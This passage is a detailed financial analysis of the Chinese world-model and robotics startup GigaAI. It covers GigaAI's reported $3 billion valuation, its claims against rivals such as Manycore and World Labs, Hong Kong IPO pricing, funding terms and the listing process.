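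These examples do not show what share of Chinese demand comes from research, data collection or the state. Repeat orders would be better evidence that the robots do useful work, especially orders from private companies that have already run them for months. Liu Yang, who heads the robot company Yuanli Wuxian, set a stricter test in an interview with *China Securities Journal* (2026), saying the industry will be mature when robots routinely work without supervision in homes and workplaces. In February Liu compared the industry to mobile phones in 2003 or 2004.

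### What a prospectus would reveal

GigaAI has not published its revenue, profit margins, losses or number of robots delivered, and as a private company it doesn't have to. A Hong Kong prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares there, would contain audited accounts for recent years. GigaAI was founded in 2023, so these would cover most of its history.

The accounts would show revenue, gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making products) and losses. Prospectuses normally also divide revenue by type of product, which would show whether GigaAI earns its money from robots, data devices or driving software, which have very different costs. Robot makers often include units sold and the value of unfilled orders, though GigaAI might give less detail.

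A prospectus would also give the share of revenue from the five largest customers, often without naming them, and identify major customers that are also suppliers. This overlap matters because money may flow both ways between GigaAI and partners such as Alibaba Cloud and Longsheng.

The accounts would also list government subsidies separately from sales, as Longsheng's half-year report does with its 19.1 million yuan of subsidies and 1.23 billion yuan of revenue. Purchases by public institutions would still count as ordinary sales, so even audited accounts might not show how much of GigaAI's demand depends on the state.

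## Whether GigaAI is China's most valuable world-model company and would be the first to list

GigaAI has published no accounts, so investors must judge it largely by comparison with other companies. Huang said in July that the new round would make GigaAI the most highly valued Chinese startup specialising in world models, that it would be the first world-model startup anywhere to go public, and that it had begun its work before Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. The first two claims are true only if very few companies count as world-model startups. On the third, GigaAI began work before Li and LeCun founded their companies, but not before they began their research.

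Under a narrow criterion, a company qualifies as a world-model company only if its main business is world models in the strict sense, meaning models that predict the effects of actions. Under a wider criterion, companies also qualify if they market 3D scene generators or ordinary video generators as world models, or if they train world models mainly for their own robots or cars.

GigaAI clearly meets the wide criterion but may not meet the narrow one. Its GigaWorld-1 model predicts the effects of actions, but is free to download. The Standard's *Embodied AI startup GigaAI plans Hong Kong IPO at US3b valuation* describes the business as robot hardware and software for industrial, commercial and domestic use. If most of GigaAI's revenue comes from robots, a criterion strict enough to exclude its rivals may also exclude GigaAI.

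### The first to go public

Companies that list in Hong Kong like to be called the first of their kind. When 51WORLD listed in December 2025, people called it China's "first Physical AI stock", according to Pandaily's *Beijing's "First Physical AI Stock" Goes Public* (2025). IT Business Net's *Mech-Mind debuts as Hong Kong's first 'embodied intelligence eye-brain-hand' stock* (2026) uses an even smaller category for a maker of cameras and software for industrial robots. Almost any company can be first if its category is small enough, so Huang's claim is informative only if investors would have treated world-model startups as a group anyway.

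The most serious counterexample is Manycore Tech, which listed in Hong Kong on April 17, 2026, three months before Huang's interview. In the Fortune profile *Manycore, the first of the Hangzhou 'Little Dragons' to go public*, Gordon (2026) describes the company as a bet on "spatial intelligence", meaning AI that can work in the physical world, and says such programs are also called world models. By that usage, a world-model company had already gone public.

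But Manycore built its business on interior-design software. Its chairman, Victor Huang, a former Nvidia engineer, co-founded the company in 2011. Its Kujiale platform lets users make 3D pictures of furnished rooms, and Coohom is the overseas version. Revenue grew by only 8.6% in 2025, to 820 million yuan, while China's property slump continued. Manycore made an operating profit of 18.6 million yuan but a net loss of 428 million.

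Manycore does train AI models, but its approach is almost the opposite of GigaAI's. GigaAI trained GigaWorld-1 on video. Victor Huang told Gordon that he doesn't believe any amount of video can teach a model the rules of the physical world, and that Manycore's collection of almost 500 million 3D objects is better training data. Manycore has used its 3D data to build SpatialLM, which interprets and generates 3D environments, and has also released SpatialGen. But a model that generates rooms, like World Labs' Marble, doesn't meet the strict definition of a world model unless it also predicts the effects of actions such as pushing a chair.

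Manycore may be moving in that direction. In August 2026 it launched Lux3D, which turns text or a picture into a 3D object. TechNode's *Chinese spatial-intelligence firm Manycore launches Lux3D and starts world-model testing* (2026) reports that the company is also testing a combination of Lux3D and SpatialGen that generates interactive 3D environments. This combination will be a world model in the strict sense only if a learned model, not a physics engine, moves the objects. Manycore began these tests four months after its IPO, so it was not a world-model company in the strict sense when it listed.

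51WORLD is a weaker counterexample because it may not develop world models. It mainly makes digital twins, 3D replicas of real places that usually record a scene without predicting it. Its digital-twin platform, 51Aes, brought in more than 79% of revenue in each of the three and a half years before the listing. A smaller platform, 51Sim, supplies simulated tests and synthetic data for automated driving and robots, so it probably competes with GigaAI's driving simulator, DriveDreamer. However, Pandaily lists 51WORLD's core technologies as 3D graphics, physical simulation and AI, and mentions no model that learns to predict a scene.

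Driving companies are a bigger problem for Huang's claim under the wide criterion. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company that trains its driving software in a world model called PonyWorld, listed on Nasdaq in November 2024. Three weeks before Huang's interview, the driving-software company Momenta opened a Hong Kong IPO to raise up to $752 million at a valuation of nearly $9 billion (Popa 2026, *Momenta IPO*). Momenta would be another counterexample if it trains its own world models.

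None of these companies specialises in world models, so GigaAI could still be first under the narrow criterion. Its chances improved in September, when the American chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs, which will not have its own IPO unless the deal fails. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, launched only in March 2026. Odyssey, another Western developer of world models, raised $310 million in June at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*).

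Going public first would be weak evidence that a company has the best technology. In *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation with a $3 billion Hong Kong IPO*, an analysis for the newsletter Bamboo Works, Yang explains that restrictions on Western investment leave Chinese AI developers dependent on a much smaller pool of domestic capital. Yang was writing about language-model companies, but GigaAI faces the same pressure. AMI Labs and Odyssey can raise large sums privately, so they have less reason to rush to go public.

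### The most highly valued in China

This claim depends on the unfinished $3 billion round. Yicai Global's *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months* gives an earlier post-money valuation of more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in April.

At $3 billion, GigaAI could well be China's most valuable world-model startup under the narrow criterion, because the better-known Chinese companies with higher valuations mostly sell robots, driving software or language models. Several of those companies count under the wide criterion, and GigaAI is valued below them.

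| Company | Main business | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momenta | Driving software | Nearly $9 billion | Hong Kong IPO, June 2026 |
| AgiBot | Robots | $5.1–6.4 billion | Reported target for an IPO, October 2025 |
| GigaAI | Robots and world models | $3 billion | Founder's account of an unfinished round, July 2026 |
| 51WORLD | Digital twins | $1.98 billion | Share price on its first morning, December 2025 |
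| EngineAI | Humanoid robots | $1.5 billion | Last known valuation as of June 2026 |

The table mixes valuations at which investors have bought shares with valuations that companies are seeking. AgiBot's figure comes from a Reuters report that it was seeking to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of HK$40 billion to HK$50 billion. AgiBot is the clearest rival under the wide criterion because it developed Genie Envisioner, one of the world models that Jin and colleagues tested in *WorldArena 2.0*. It has also delivered far more robots than GigaAI has announced.

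*Humanoid robot maker EngineAI files for a Hong Kong IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially in June. EngineAI plans to supply Duolun with at least twice as many robots as GigaAI's Wuxi plan covers, yet GigaAI is seeking twice EngineAI's last known valuation. Investors who agree to that price must expect GigaAI's models to be worth much more than its robots, or must believe that EngineAI's value has risen since it was last valued.

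The wide criterion also includes video-generation companies. Kuaishou, the short-video company that makes the Kling generator, has been public since 2021 and is worth several times GigaAI's $3 billion. Shengshu, a Beijing startup that makes the video generator Vidu, helped develop Vidar, which Jin and colleagues also tested. A company with a good video generator already has much of what it needs to build a world model for robots, as GigaAI showed by building GigaWorld-1 on Alibaba's Wan.

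The word "startup" excludes Alibaba, Kuaishou and some of GigaAI's other potential competitors, including Huawei. Huawei trains its driving software on rare traffic situations generated by its own "world engine". Its investment arm also co-led a funding round for GigaAI in November 2025, according to Pandaily's *Huawei Habo Invests in Physical AI Startup "GigaAI"* (2025). Large companies like these can fund world models with profits from other products and give the models away, as Alibaba does with some versions of Wan. GigaAI can therefore be the most valuable startup in its category and still have little power to charge for its models.

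### The earlier start

The dates support Huang if he meant companies. GigaAI started in 2023 and published the DriveDreamer paper that September. World Labs started in 2024 and that December first showed its 3D scenes generated from single pictures. LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and AMI Labs launched the following March. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints on his method of predicting compressed representations, which researchers associated with him released in late May 2026.

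According to ifeng Tech, though, Huang said his startup had begun developing the technology before Li and LeCun, which sounds like a comparison with the two researchers themselves. That claim is wrong. In 2018 Li and colleagues at Stanford trained a simulated agent with what they called a "world-model" network, which predicted the consequences of the agent's actions. In 2019, four years before DriveDreamer addressed the same subject, LeCun and two colleagues trained a driving policy inside a learned model of traffic. LeCun's position paper on world models followed in 2022.

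The choice of Li and LeCun also leaves out Wayve, a British self-driving company that introduced its driving world model GAIA-1 in June 2023, three months before the DriveDreamer paper. Gasgoo's *With 1 billion yuan invested* says more modestly that GigaAI's driving models were reportedly among the pioneering efforts to apply world models to the physical world. That claim is easier to defend, since DriveDreamer was one of several driving world models that appeared in 2023.

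GigaAI started earlier than the two Western companies, World Labs and AMI Labs, but is valued lower than either. AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, entirely in AMD shares (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*). World Labs had raised roughly $1 billion. Soon after opening, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment and about $4.5 billion after it.

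The World Labs price is the most useful of these because it covers a whole company whose main product is a world model in the wide sense. But the price also reflects AMD's own reasons for buying. AMD was already an investor and had spent a year helping World Labs run its models on AMD chips. AMD is also hiring Li as chief scientist and hopes to catch up with Nvidia in AI for robots and cars. An ordinary buyer of GigaAI shares would get none of those benefits. World Labs (2026) expects the sale to close by the end of the year, if regulators approve it.

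### How Hong Kong has priced AI and robotics companies

Hong Kong listings raised almost $14 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a surge driven by AI companies. The language-model developers Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax listed a day apart in January, and individual investors applied for more than 1,000 times the shares available to them in each listing.

| Company | Business | Listed | Offer price | Change from offer price |
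|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51WORLD | Digital twins | December 30, 2025 | HK$30.50 | +24% by late morning on the first day |
| Zhipu | Language models | January 8, 2026 | HK$116.20 | About +650% by mid-April |
| MiniMax | Language models | January 9, 2026 | HK$165 | About +450% by mid-April |
| Manycore | Design software and 3D models | April 17, 2026 | HK$7.62 | +144% at first close (HK$18.60) |
| Adaspace | AI satellites | November 13, 2026 | HK$24.90 | −1.2% in first-day trading |
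| Changzhou Microintelligence | Industrial robots | December 4, 2026 | HK$12.07 | +91% at first-day high (HK$23.10) |

Manycore's debut is the closest precedent for a listing sold on world models. Investors who bought at the offer price more than doubled their money in a day, even though the company's revenue was growing slowly and its AI products were new. TechNode reports that in the first half of 2026, most of which came before the listing, Manycore's adjusted net profit (which leaves out certain costs) more than tripled to 55.4 million yuan and its revenue from new AI products rose 177%. GigaAI could point to Manycore as evidence of demand for shares in this field. But Manycore could show investors 820 million yuan of annual revenue, and GigaAI has not published any revenue figures.

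The price-to-sales ratio, a company's market value divided by its annual revenue, better shows how optimistic investors have been. Yang, writing some time after July, put the ratio at 577 for Zhipu and about 175 for MiniMax. If Zhipu's revenue grew tenfold and its share price stayed the same, its ratio would still be about 58. 51WORLD's value on its first morning of trading was about 48 times its 2024 revenue of $41 million. Moonshot AI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $50 billion in its IPO, or about 167 times its annualised revenue in June. This ratio is less reliable because annualised revenue multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve, and usage can drop quickly.

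Newly listed shares can reach such prices when few of them are available to trade. Zhipu's IPO raised only HK$4.35 billion, and a lock-up stopped some existing shareholders from selling for six months. After the lock-up expired in July, Zhipu sold another HK$33.6 billion of shares, nearly eight times its IPO and a record for a company already listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax sold HK$16 billion. Scarcity alone can't explain sales of that size, so large investors were evidently also willing to pay high prices.

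Investors also had few alternatives at the time, because Zhipu and MiniMax were the first companies listed in Hong Kong that focused almost entirely on language models. A similar lack of alternatives is one reason for a company to want to be the "first world-model stock", the phrase in Zhidongxi's headline about GigaAI. Fund managers who want to invest in world models would have one obvious share to buy. The advantage would be smaller if they already see Manycore as the world-model share, and it would shrink as more companies listed. Besides Moonshot, Yang names 01.AI, Baichuan and StepFun as Chinese AI companies preparing or considering listings, and warns that a glut could make investors more selective.

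By November, investors seemed less enthusiastic about AI listings. Adaspace, which raised HK$750 million, opened 1.8% below its offer price on November 13, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI satellite maker Adaspace slips in Hong Kong debut* (2026). The Hang Seng index was down 0.5%, so Adaspace did only slightly worse than the market, but earlier AI listings had soared whatever the market did.

Zhipu and MiniMax then fell sharply on at least four of the next eight trading days:

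| Date | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| November 16 | More than −13% | More than −10% |
| November 20 | −10.5% | −8.3% |
| November 23 | −7.0% | −6.7% |
| November 25 | More than −8% | More than −10% |

Eastmoney's *港股大模型概念股走低 MINIMAX跌超13%* (2026) and *港股大模型股集体下挫 MINIMAX跌超10%* (2026) give the figures for the first two dates, and TMTPost's *港股人工智能股多数走弱，MINIMAX跌超7%* and Yicai give the others. All the figures were taken during trading, three of them around the opening, and the shares may have recovered by the close. News services are also more likely to report a sharp fall than a quiet day. If every fall had lasted and the shares had not moved on the other four days, MiniMax would have lost about a third of its value, and Zhipu slightly less. Chip companies also fell on November 23, so investors were not worried only about language models.

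Robot makers may still be an exception. Changzhou Microintelligence, which makes AI-controlled industrial robots, announced on December 4 that its shares had nearly doubled at one point on their first day. The offering was small, at about HK$450 million, and only a tenth of the shares were set aside for individual investors, who applied for more than 2,500 times that number. That figure exaggerates demand, because individual investors in Hong Kong often borrow to apply for far more shares than they expect to receive. The rest of the shares went to international buyers, mostly institutions, and were oversubscribed only 1.32 times. If GigaAI wants to raise several times as much as Microintelligence did, it will depend mainly on institutions.

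## What a $3 billion valuation means and whether it can be justified

A $3 billion valuation means that investors would buy a small part of GigaAI at a price that values the whole company at $3 billion. GigaAI has published no revenue figures, so that price depends on what investors expect world models to do for robots and how much of the benefit they expect GigaAI to keep.

### Pre-money and post-money valuation

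A pre-money valuation is the value that a company and its investors agree on before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation adds that money:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

GigaAI has not said how much it is raising. Zhou converts the $3 billion valuation to about 20.3 billion yuan, and Gasgoo describes it as post-money. On that basis, if GigaAI raised a hypothetical 1 billion yuan, the new investors would get 1 ÷ 20.3, or 4.9%, of the company, and the pre-money valuation would be 19.3 billion yuan. If the $3 billion were pre-money instead, the same investment would buy 4.7%. ifeng Tech's headline calls it a "pre-IPO" valuation, which only means that it comes before the listing.

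The distinction between pre-money and post-money valuations matters more when comparing one round with the next. The Standard's *Moonshot AI plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August IFR reports* says that Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $35 billion, so the investors got 10%. Moonshot then approached investors about another round at $50 billion pre-money. The number of shares stays the same between the rounds, so comparing the first round's post-money valuation with the second's pre-money valuation shows that Moonshot was asking for 43% more per share.

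GigaAI's valuation was just over 10 billion yuan after its April round, and the new figure is about twice that. Some of the increase is cash from investors, since GigaAI raised 1 billion yuan in June and, in the hypothetical, would raise another billion now. On those assumptions, the price per share has risen by 75% to 83% since April, depending on the June price, which GigaAI did not disclose. Over the same period, GigaAI started its pilot at FAW Mould, announced the plan for 1,000 robots in Wuxi and released GigaWorld-1. These are signs of progress, but there is no public evidence that any of them brought in much money.

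### Why the headline figure can overstate a company's worth

The hypothetical round values all of GigaAI at the price per share that investors paid for 4.9% of it. A founder can sell a stake that small to the most optimistic investors, but selling the whole company at the same price per share would require a buyer willing to pay about twenty times as much.

Investors' shares also often carry rights that the founder's and employees' ordinary shares lack. A common one is a liquidation preference, which lets investors take their money back first if the company is sold or wound up. If GigaAI did badly and was sold for 5 billion yuan, the new investors' 4.9% would be worth about 246 million yuan as ordinary shares, but with the preference they would get back their full 1 billion yuan.

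An ordinary share is therefore worth less than the investors paid for theirs, and a valuation that applies their price to every share is too high. The size of the error depends on how likely a bad outcome is. Such rights normally end when a company lists, so investors who were sure of an early IPO would pay little extra for them.

### GigaAI's funding rounds

Zhou's July list of GigaAI's rounds goes from Pre-A+ in August 2025 to Pre-B in March 2026, with no Series A in between. Pandaily reported two rounds in that gap that belong in the table, one co-led by Huawei's investment arm in November 2025 and a $28 million Series A2.

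| Date | Round | Amount | Investors named | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Seed | About 10 million yuan or more | – | – |
| September 2024 | Angel and angel+ | Nearly 50 million yuan | – | – |
| February 2025 | Angel++ | Tens of millions of yuan | – | – |
| August 2025 | Pre-A and Pre-A+ | Several hundred million yuan | – | – |
| November 2025 | Series A | – | Huawei's investment arm | – |
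| Late 2025 | Series A2 | About 200 million yuan | – | – |
| March 2026 | Pre-B | Nearly 1 billion yuan | See April | – |
| April 2026 | B1 | About 1.5 billion yuan | China Fortune-Tech Capital, Shanghai's semiconductor fund, Yili's venture arm (March or April) | Over 10 billion yuan |
| June 2026 | B2 | 1 billion yuan | Lion City Capital, China-Belgium Fund, JIC Investment, Wanxiang Qianchao, Fosun's venture arm | – |
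| Reported July 2026 | Not announced as complete | – | – | $3 billion (about 20.3 billion yuan) |

GigaAI raised most of its money in about three months of 2026. The speed suggests strong demand, and *Securities Times*' *极佳视界再获10亿元B2轮融资 加速生产力场景规模化落地* reports that investors offered far more in June than GigaAI sought. Zhidongxi reports this in almost the same words, so both articles probably come from one press release. They also report that three existing investors, Guozhong Capital, Fortune Capital and Turing Asset Management, put in more than their allotted amounts. Existing investors usually know a company better than outsiders, but they also gain on paper when a new round raises the value of their earlier shares.

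### Who the investors are and what else they may want

GigaAI's backers include state funds, industrial companies and financial firms, and a high price doesn't mean the same thing to each of them.

The state group includes JIC Investment, Shanghai's semiconductor fund and an investment company owned by the city of Guangzhou. Besides a financial return, public funds may want jobs, tax revenue, a local factory or progress on a national technology goal. A fund with such goals can reasonably pay more than GigaAI's likely profits would justify, because the city or the country also benefits. A pension fund buying GigaAI's shares in Hong Kong would not have those reasons to pay more.

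The industrial investors may want GigaAI as a customer or a supplier. Wanxiang Qianchao makes car parts and could sell bearings for robots' joints. Yili is a dairy company whose factories could use robots. Huawei sells AI chips, which GigaAI needs in large numbers. Huawei also develops its own world models, so a stake lets it observe a potential competitor.

Financial firms such as Singapore's Lion City Capital and Fortune Capital mainly want to sell at a profit, and an IPO is usually their best opportunity. They also invest in several companies at once. China Fortune-Tech Capital, one of GigaAI's investors, joined a March funding round for Robotera, a Chinese robot maker whose valuation then passed 10 billion yuan, according to ROBOTERA (2026). The firm's investment in GigaAI is therefore weak evidence that it expects GigaAI to beat its rivals.

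Zhang Yang, the founder of Huakong Fund, has invested in GigaAI repeatedly. He told *China Securities Journal* that the first investment depended on seeing something other people had missed, while the second and third depended on milestones. The newspaper reports that investors now look at products and delivery as well as leaderboards. Huang said that every technical judgement has to end in a milestone people can verify. One milestone outsiders can check is the release of a model called GigaBrain-1. In June, GigaAI planned to release it by the end of September, but the version it described in August was GigaBrain-0.7.

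### Redemption rights

A redemption right lets investors make a company, or sometimes its founder, buy back their shares. Investors often tie it to a listing deadline. If the company misses the deadline, they can demand their original investment back, usually with interest. For example, an investor who put in 1 billion yuan at 8% simple interest could claim 1.24 billion yuan after three years.

Redemption rights can leave a company owing investors more than it can pay. JIIOV, a Chinese maker of fingerprint sensors for phones, had 265 million yuan of assets and 854 million yuan of liabilities at the end of 2025, according to *Economic Information Daily*. Most of the liabilities came from shares that investors could redeem. JIIOV had 125 million yuan in cash, so it could not have bought those shares back. Its prospectus says that only a completed Hong Kong listing ends the redemption rights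 permanently, and that they revive if the IPO fails or the company withdraws it.

These liabilities can make a company's finances look worse than they are, because they disappear when it lists, without the company paying any cash. JIIOV lost 14.4 million yuan in 2025 under standard accounting rules but made 20.5 million by its own adjusted measure, which excludes changes in the redemption liability and the cost of paying staff in shares.

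It is unclear whether GigaAI's investors hold redemption rights, because reports on its rounds give amounts, names and one valuation, but not the terms. Some may well hold them, since such rights are common in Chinese private funding. If the rights covered all 3.5 billion yuan raised between March and June, on the terms in the hypothetical example, GigaAI would owe about 4.3 billion yuan after three years without a listing. In that case, it would need an IPO much more urgently than Huang's talk of being first suggests.

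### The case for $3 billion

JRJ's *三个月累计融资约35亿，极佳视界目标估值30亿美元* (2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese financial portal, describes the investment as a bet that world models will become the base for training robots and cars, and that GigaAI can use its models to earn revenue from software, data and engineering. The bet assumes that world models make robot training much cheaper, that GigaAI's are among the best, that customers will pay for the result, and that larger rivals will not take the profit.

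The claim about **cheaper training** addresses a real problem, since a robot that has learned to handle one object often needs new recordings for another object or workstation. GigaAI told *China Securities Journal* that its world model produces data 10 to 100 times as efficiently as recording on real robots. In the newspaper's laundry example, when smooth, soft clothes made the robot grip in the wrong place and fold badly, GigaAI's engineers fed the failures back into training, used the world model to generate variations of them, and tested the robot again.

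If the figure is right, generating data is cheap, but that is valuable only if the data can replace recordings. The newspaper also reports GigaAI's figures from an early stage, when generated data made up more than 90% of training data and GigaBrain-0 succeeded more than 90% of the time on clothes it had never seen. GigaAI's paper reported only that the success rate passed 80%. By August 2026, generated data had fallen to 11% of GigaBrain-0.7's training hours.

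GigaBrain-0.7 used 4,153 hours of generated data and 20,536 hours from real robots. If each generated hour replaced one hour of robot recording at a tenth of the cost, GigaAI would have saved about 15% of the cost of recording all the data on robots. At a hundredth of the cost, it would have saved 17%. So whether generated data is 10 or 100 times cheaper hardly matters unless GigaAI can use far more of it than it does now. This rough calculation leaves out other uses of world models, such as testing policies without a robot, which may turn out to be worth more.

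GigaAI supports the claim that its models are among the best with a series of first places on benchmarks. Besides the rankings on RoboChallenge and WorldArena, Zhidongxi reports that GigaWorld-Policy came first on RoboCasa365, a simulated test of household tasks, ahead of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. Few startups have competed on so many benchmarks, and it would be hard to do well on all of them with a bad model. But the article is careless with numbers. In one sentence, it gives GigaWorld-1's WorldArena score as 34 and calls the model the first to pass 60.

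The rankings probably show that GigaAI is one of the better developers in its field, but not that it has a lasting lead, since GigaBrain's position against π0.5 has changed with the choice of tasks. To justify a $3 billion valuation, GigaAI would have to stay near the front for years. Chen Boyuan, the founder of Ni Juzhen, a rival world-model startup from Peking University, told *China Securities Journal* that early investors kept asking whether the company was really building its own base model. GigaAI only partly passes that test, because it trained GigaWorld-1 on a large collection of its own data but started from Alibaba's Wan.

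**Customers' willingness to pay** is the hardest part of the valuation to support, because most of GigaAI's named deals are pilots or framework agreements. Better evidence comes from Extreme Vision, a Hong Kong-listed company that sells image-analysis software and large-model systems for businesses. Its *截至2026年6月30日止六个月的中期业绩公告* (2026) shows that revenue from the large-model systems rose from 1.8 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 84.8 million a year later, as customers increased from 2 to 16. Chinese businesses will evidently spend millions of yuan each on AI they find useful, and a supplier with almost no sales one year can have substantial sales the next.

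But software is much easier to install than a robot. GigaAI has to adapt its robots and models to each site and prove that they work there, which takes people and time. Even Extreme Vision lost 40.8 million yuan in the half-year. Song Peng, an investment banker at China Renaissance, told *China Securities Journal* that revenue need not be the main measure for a company still proving its technology, but value to real customers was becoming more important. That is a fair way to judge a young laboratory, but it is less convincing for a company that wants to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $3 billion.

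The remaining question is **who would keep the profit**. Chen, like Huang, sees China's many nearby factories as an advantage over foreign competitors, but Alibaba, AgiBot and Robotera share that advantage. A better argument for GigaAI is that some customers will want an independent supplier. JD.com, for example, competes with Alibaba in online retail and may not want its warehouses to depend on Alibaba's models.

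However, large companies such as Alibaba can give their models away, and some startups abroad have more money than GigaAI. GigaAI's three rounds of 2026 raised $518 million by Yicai Global's conversion. AMI Labs, whose investors include Nvidia and Samsung according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*, raised about twice that in one round. If several companies offer similar models, the savings from cheaper training will mostly go to customers through lower prices, even if the rest of the argument is true. World models could therefore transform robotics without making GigaAI very profitable.

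Paying $3 billion could make sense even if the four claims are unlikely to all be true. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7⁴, or 24%. If GigaAI would otherwise be worth nothing, the price is justified when success would be worth at least $12.5 billion, before allowing for the years of waiting. At 50% each, the chance falls to about 6% and success would have to be worth $48 billion. Modest differences in confidence therefore lead to very different valuations, so sensible investors could disagree widely about what GigaAI is worth.

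### How much revenue would $3 billion need?

Dividing the valuation by a price-to-sales ratio gives the annual revenue that would justify it. The lowest ratio below comes from Higgsfield, an AI video company in San Francisco. Sacra's *Higgsfield* puts its valuation at $5.4 billion and estimates its annualised revenue at $1.35 billion in October 2026. The last column assumes a price of 500,000 yuan per robot, roughly the price in AI² Robotics' deal with HKC.

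| Price-to-sales ratio | Company with about that ratio | Revenue GigaAI would need | Equivalent in robots per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Higgsfield | 5.1 billion yuan ($750 million) | 10,000 |
| 48 | 51WORLD, on its first morning of trading | 420 million yuan ($63 million) | 850 |
| 175 | MiniMax, in the second half of 2026 | 116 million yuan ($17 million) | 230 |

Higgsfield's ratio may be too low, because its revenue has grown very fast and investors may have set its valuation when sales were much smaller. MiniMax's ratio is unusually high, and its shares fell sharply in November.

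At MiniMax's ratio of valuation to revenue, the Wuxi plan's estimated 170 million yuan a year could justify the whole $3 billion if GigaAI kept about 70% of the revenue and Longsheng got the rest. Even if GigaAI kept all of it, it would need two and a half such plans at 51WORLD's ratio and 30 at Higgsfield's. Extreme Vision's revenue was 165 million yuan in the first half of 2026. If GigaAI brought in twice that in a full year, $3 billion would be about 62 times its revenue.

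Investors are paying for future sales, though, so it is more useful to estimate how much GigaAI would eventually have to sell. If they want a return of 25% a year, which is not excessive for such a risky company, GigaAI would have to be worth $9.2 billion after five years. If it were then an established business valued at ten times its revenue, it would need annual revenue of about $920 million, or 6.2 billion yuan. That is roughly 12,000 robots a year at 500,000 yuan each, and more if prices fall or if GigaAI issues new shares in the meantime.

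This target is ambitious for a company whose largest announced plan is 1,000 robots in three years, but it isn't absurd. AgiBot had delivered 20,000 robots by September 2026. Software, particularly the driving simulator, could also provide part of the revenue at a higher profit margin.

### Warnings of a bubble

In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that the humanoid robot industry had to balance fast growth against the risk of a bubble. China had more than 150 humanoid makers by then, and over half were startups or had come from other industries. Li was particularly concerned that many very similar products would reach the market and squeeze out research.

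Funding sped up after that warning. Caixin's *China’s AI² Robotics Raises Fresh Funds at Over 10 Billion Yuan Valuation* (2026) described highly valued robotics startups as racing to sell products and list before "a predicted market consolidation", when weak companies fail or sell to stronger ones. AI² Robotics passed a valuation of 10 billion yuan in February, Robotera in March and GigaAI in April. Dina wrote of "a wave of robot listings" in June.

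World-model startups have raised money just as quickly. According to *China Securities Journal*, Ni Juzhen raised more than $100 million in a seed-stage round, normally a company's smallest, and Liuxing Kongjian, which is about a year old, has completed six rounds.

Three companies passed the same round number in three months, which suggests that investors price these startups largely by comparison with each other. Prices set this way can be consistent and still be wrong. If one well-known robot company had a poor listing, investors would probably lower their valuations of the others, including GigaAI, regardless of what its models could do.

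The usual reply is that new technologies do not grow smoothly. Song expects world-model companies to stay flat for long periods and then jump when a model improves or there is enough training data. On that view, low sales today are not evidence of a bubble. This may well be right, but investors would also make this argument during a bubble, and Song's bank earns fees from advising world-model startups. Li Jun of Yanyuan Ventures, which has invested in Ni Juzhen, likewise wants such companies to get the underlying research right first, but that kind of patience is hard to combine with a race to list.

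The Chinese government is also encouraging the investment that Li Chao warned about. In July 2026 seven government departments included on-device world models in a national programme of innovation challenges, and state funds have bought shares in GigaAI. This doesn't contradict his warning, since a government can want a strong robot industry without wanting 150 companies to build the same robot. The warning applies less to GigaAI than to a company that only assembles humanoids, because GigaAI develops its own models.

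A consolidation could even help GigaAI, which raised 3.5 billion yuan while money was easy to get and could hire engineers from failed rivals. The company has not disclosed its annual spending, so it is unclear how long that money will last. Even if GigaAI survived, investors who bought at a $3 billion valuation could lose money, because the next buyers might value it at less.

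## What a company must do to list in Hong Kong

GigaAI has publicly completed one step towards a Hong Kong listing, its conversion to a joint-stock company. It probably qualifies under Chapter 18C, the exchange's rules for technology companies with little or no revenue, though several tests depend on figures it has not published. GigaAI could apply in 2026 and may already have done so. It almost certainly can't start trading in 2026, and a start in the first half of 2027 would need a nearly flawless application.

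### From conversion to the first trade

A company incorporated in mainland China goes through these steps:

1. It becomes a joint-stock company by turning its net assets into shares, and it sets up the board and shareholder meetings that a listed company needs. GigaAI had done this by mid-September.
2. It appoints one or more sponsors, the banks that investigate the business and take responsibility for the application. The exchange requires at least two months between this appointment and the application.
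3. The sponsors send the exchange an application with a nearly complete draft of the prospectus.
4. Within three working days, the company files with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the mainland's market regulator. The CSRC checks whether the listing would break mainland law or harm national security, not whether the shares are worth buying. It has 20 working days to decide once the papers are complete, but its questions stop the clock.
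5. The exchange and Hong Kong's own regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), comment on the draft and the company revises it. They aim to need no more than 40 business days if two rounds of comments are enough. The company's time to reply comes on top.
6. The exchange's Listing Committee holds a hearing. A mainland company needs the CSRC's clearance first.
7. The company publishes a near-final prospectus, and its banks ask institutions how many shares they would buy and at what price.
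8. It publishes the final prospectus, takes orders from the public for a few days, sets the price and starts trading.

The shares sold this way are H shares, which are shares of a mainland company listed in Hong Kong. GigaAI's existing investors would have to convert their own shares into H shares before selling them on the exchange, and the conversion also requires a filing with the CSRC.

The last two steps can take about three weeks. Zhipu started trading on January 8, 2026, 20 days after publishing its near-final prospectus, and MiniMax took 19 days. The review before the hearing varies much more in length. Manycore first applied in February 2025 and listed 14 months later, in April 2026. An application lapses after six months, so a company still under review by then has to renew it with newer accounts.

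The process from application to trading would take about four months with two rounds of comments, prompt replies and no problems at the CSRC. Regulators' targets are based on clean applications, as Manycore's experience shows.

### Why nobody may know that a company has applied

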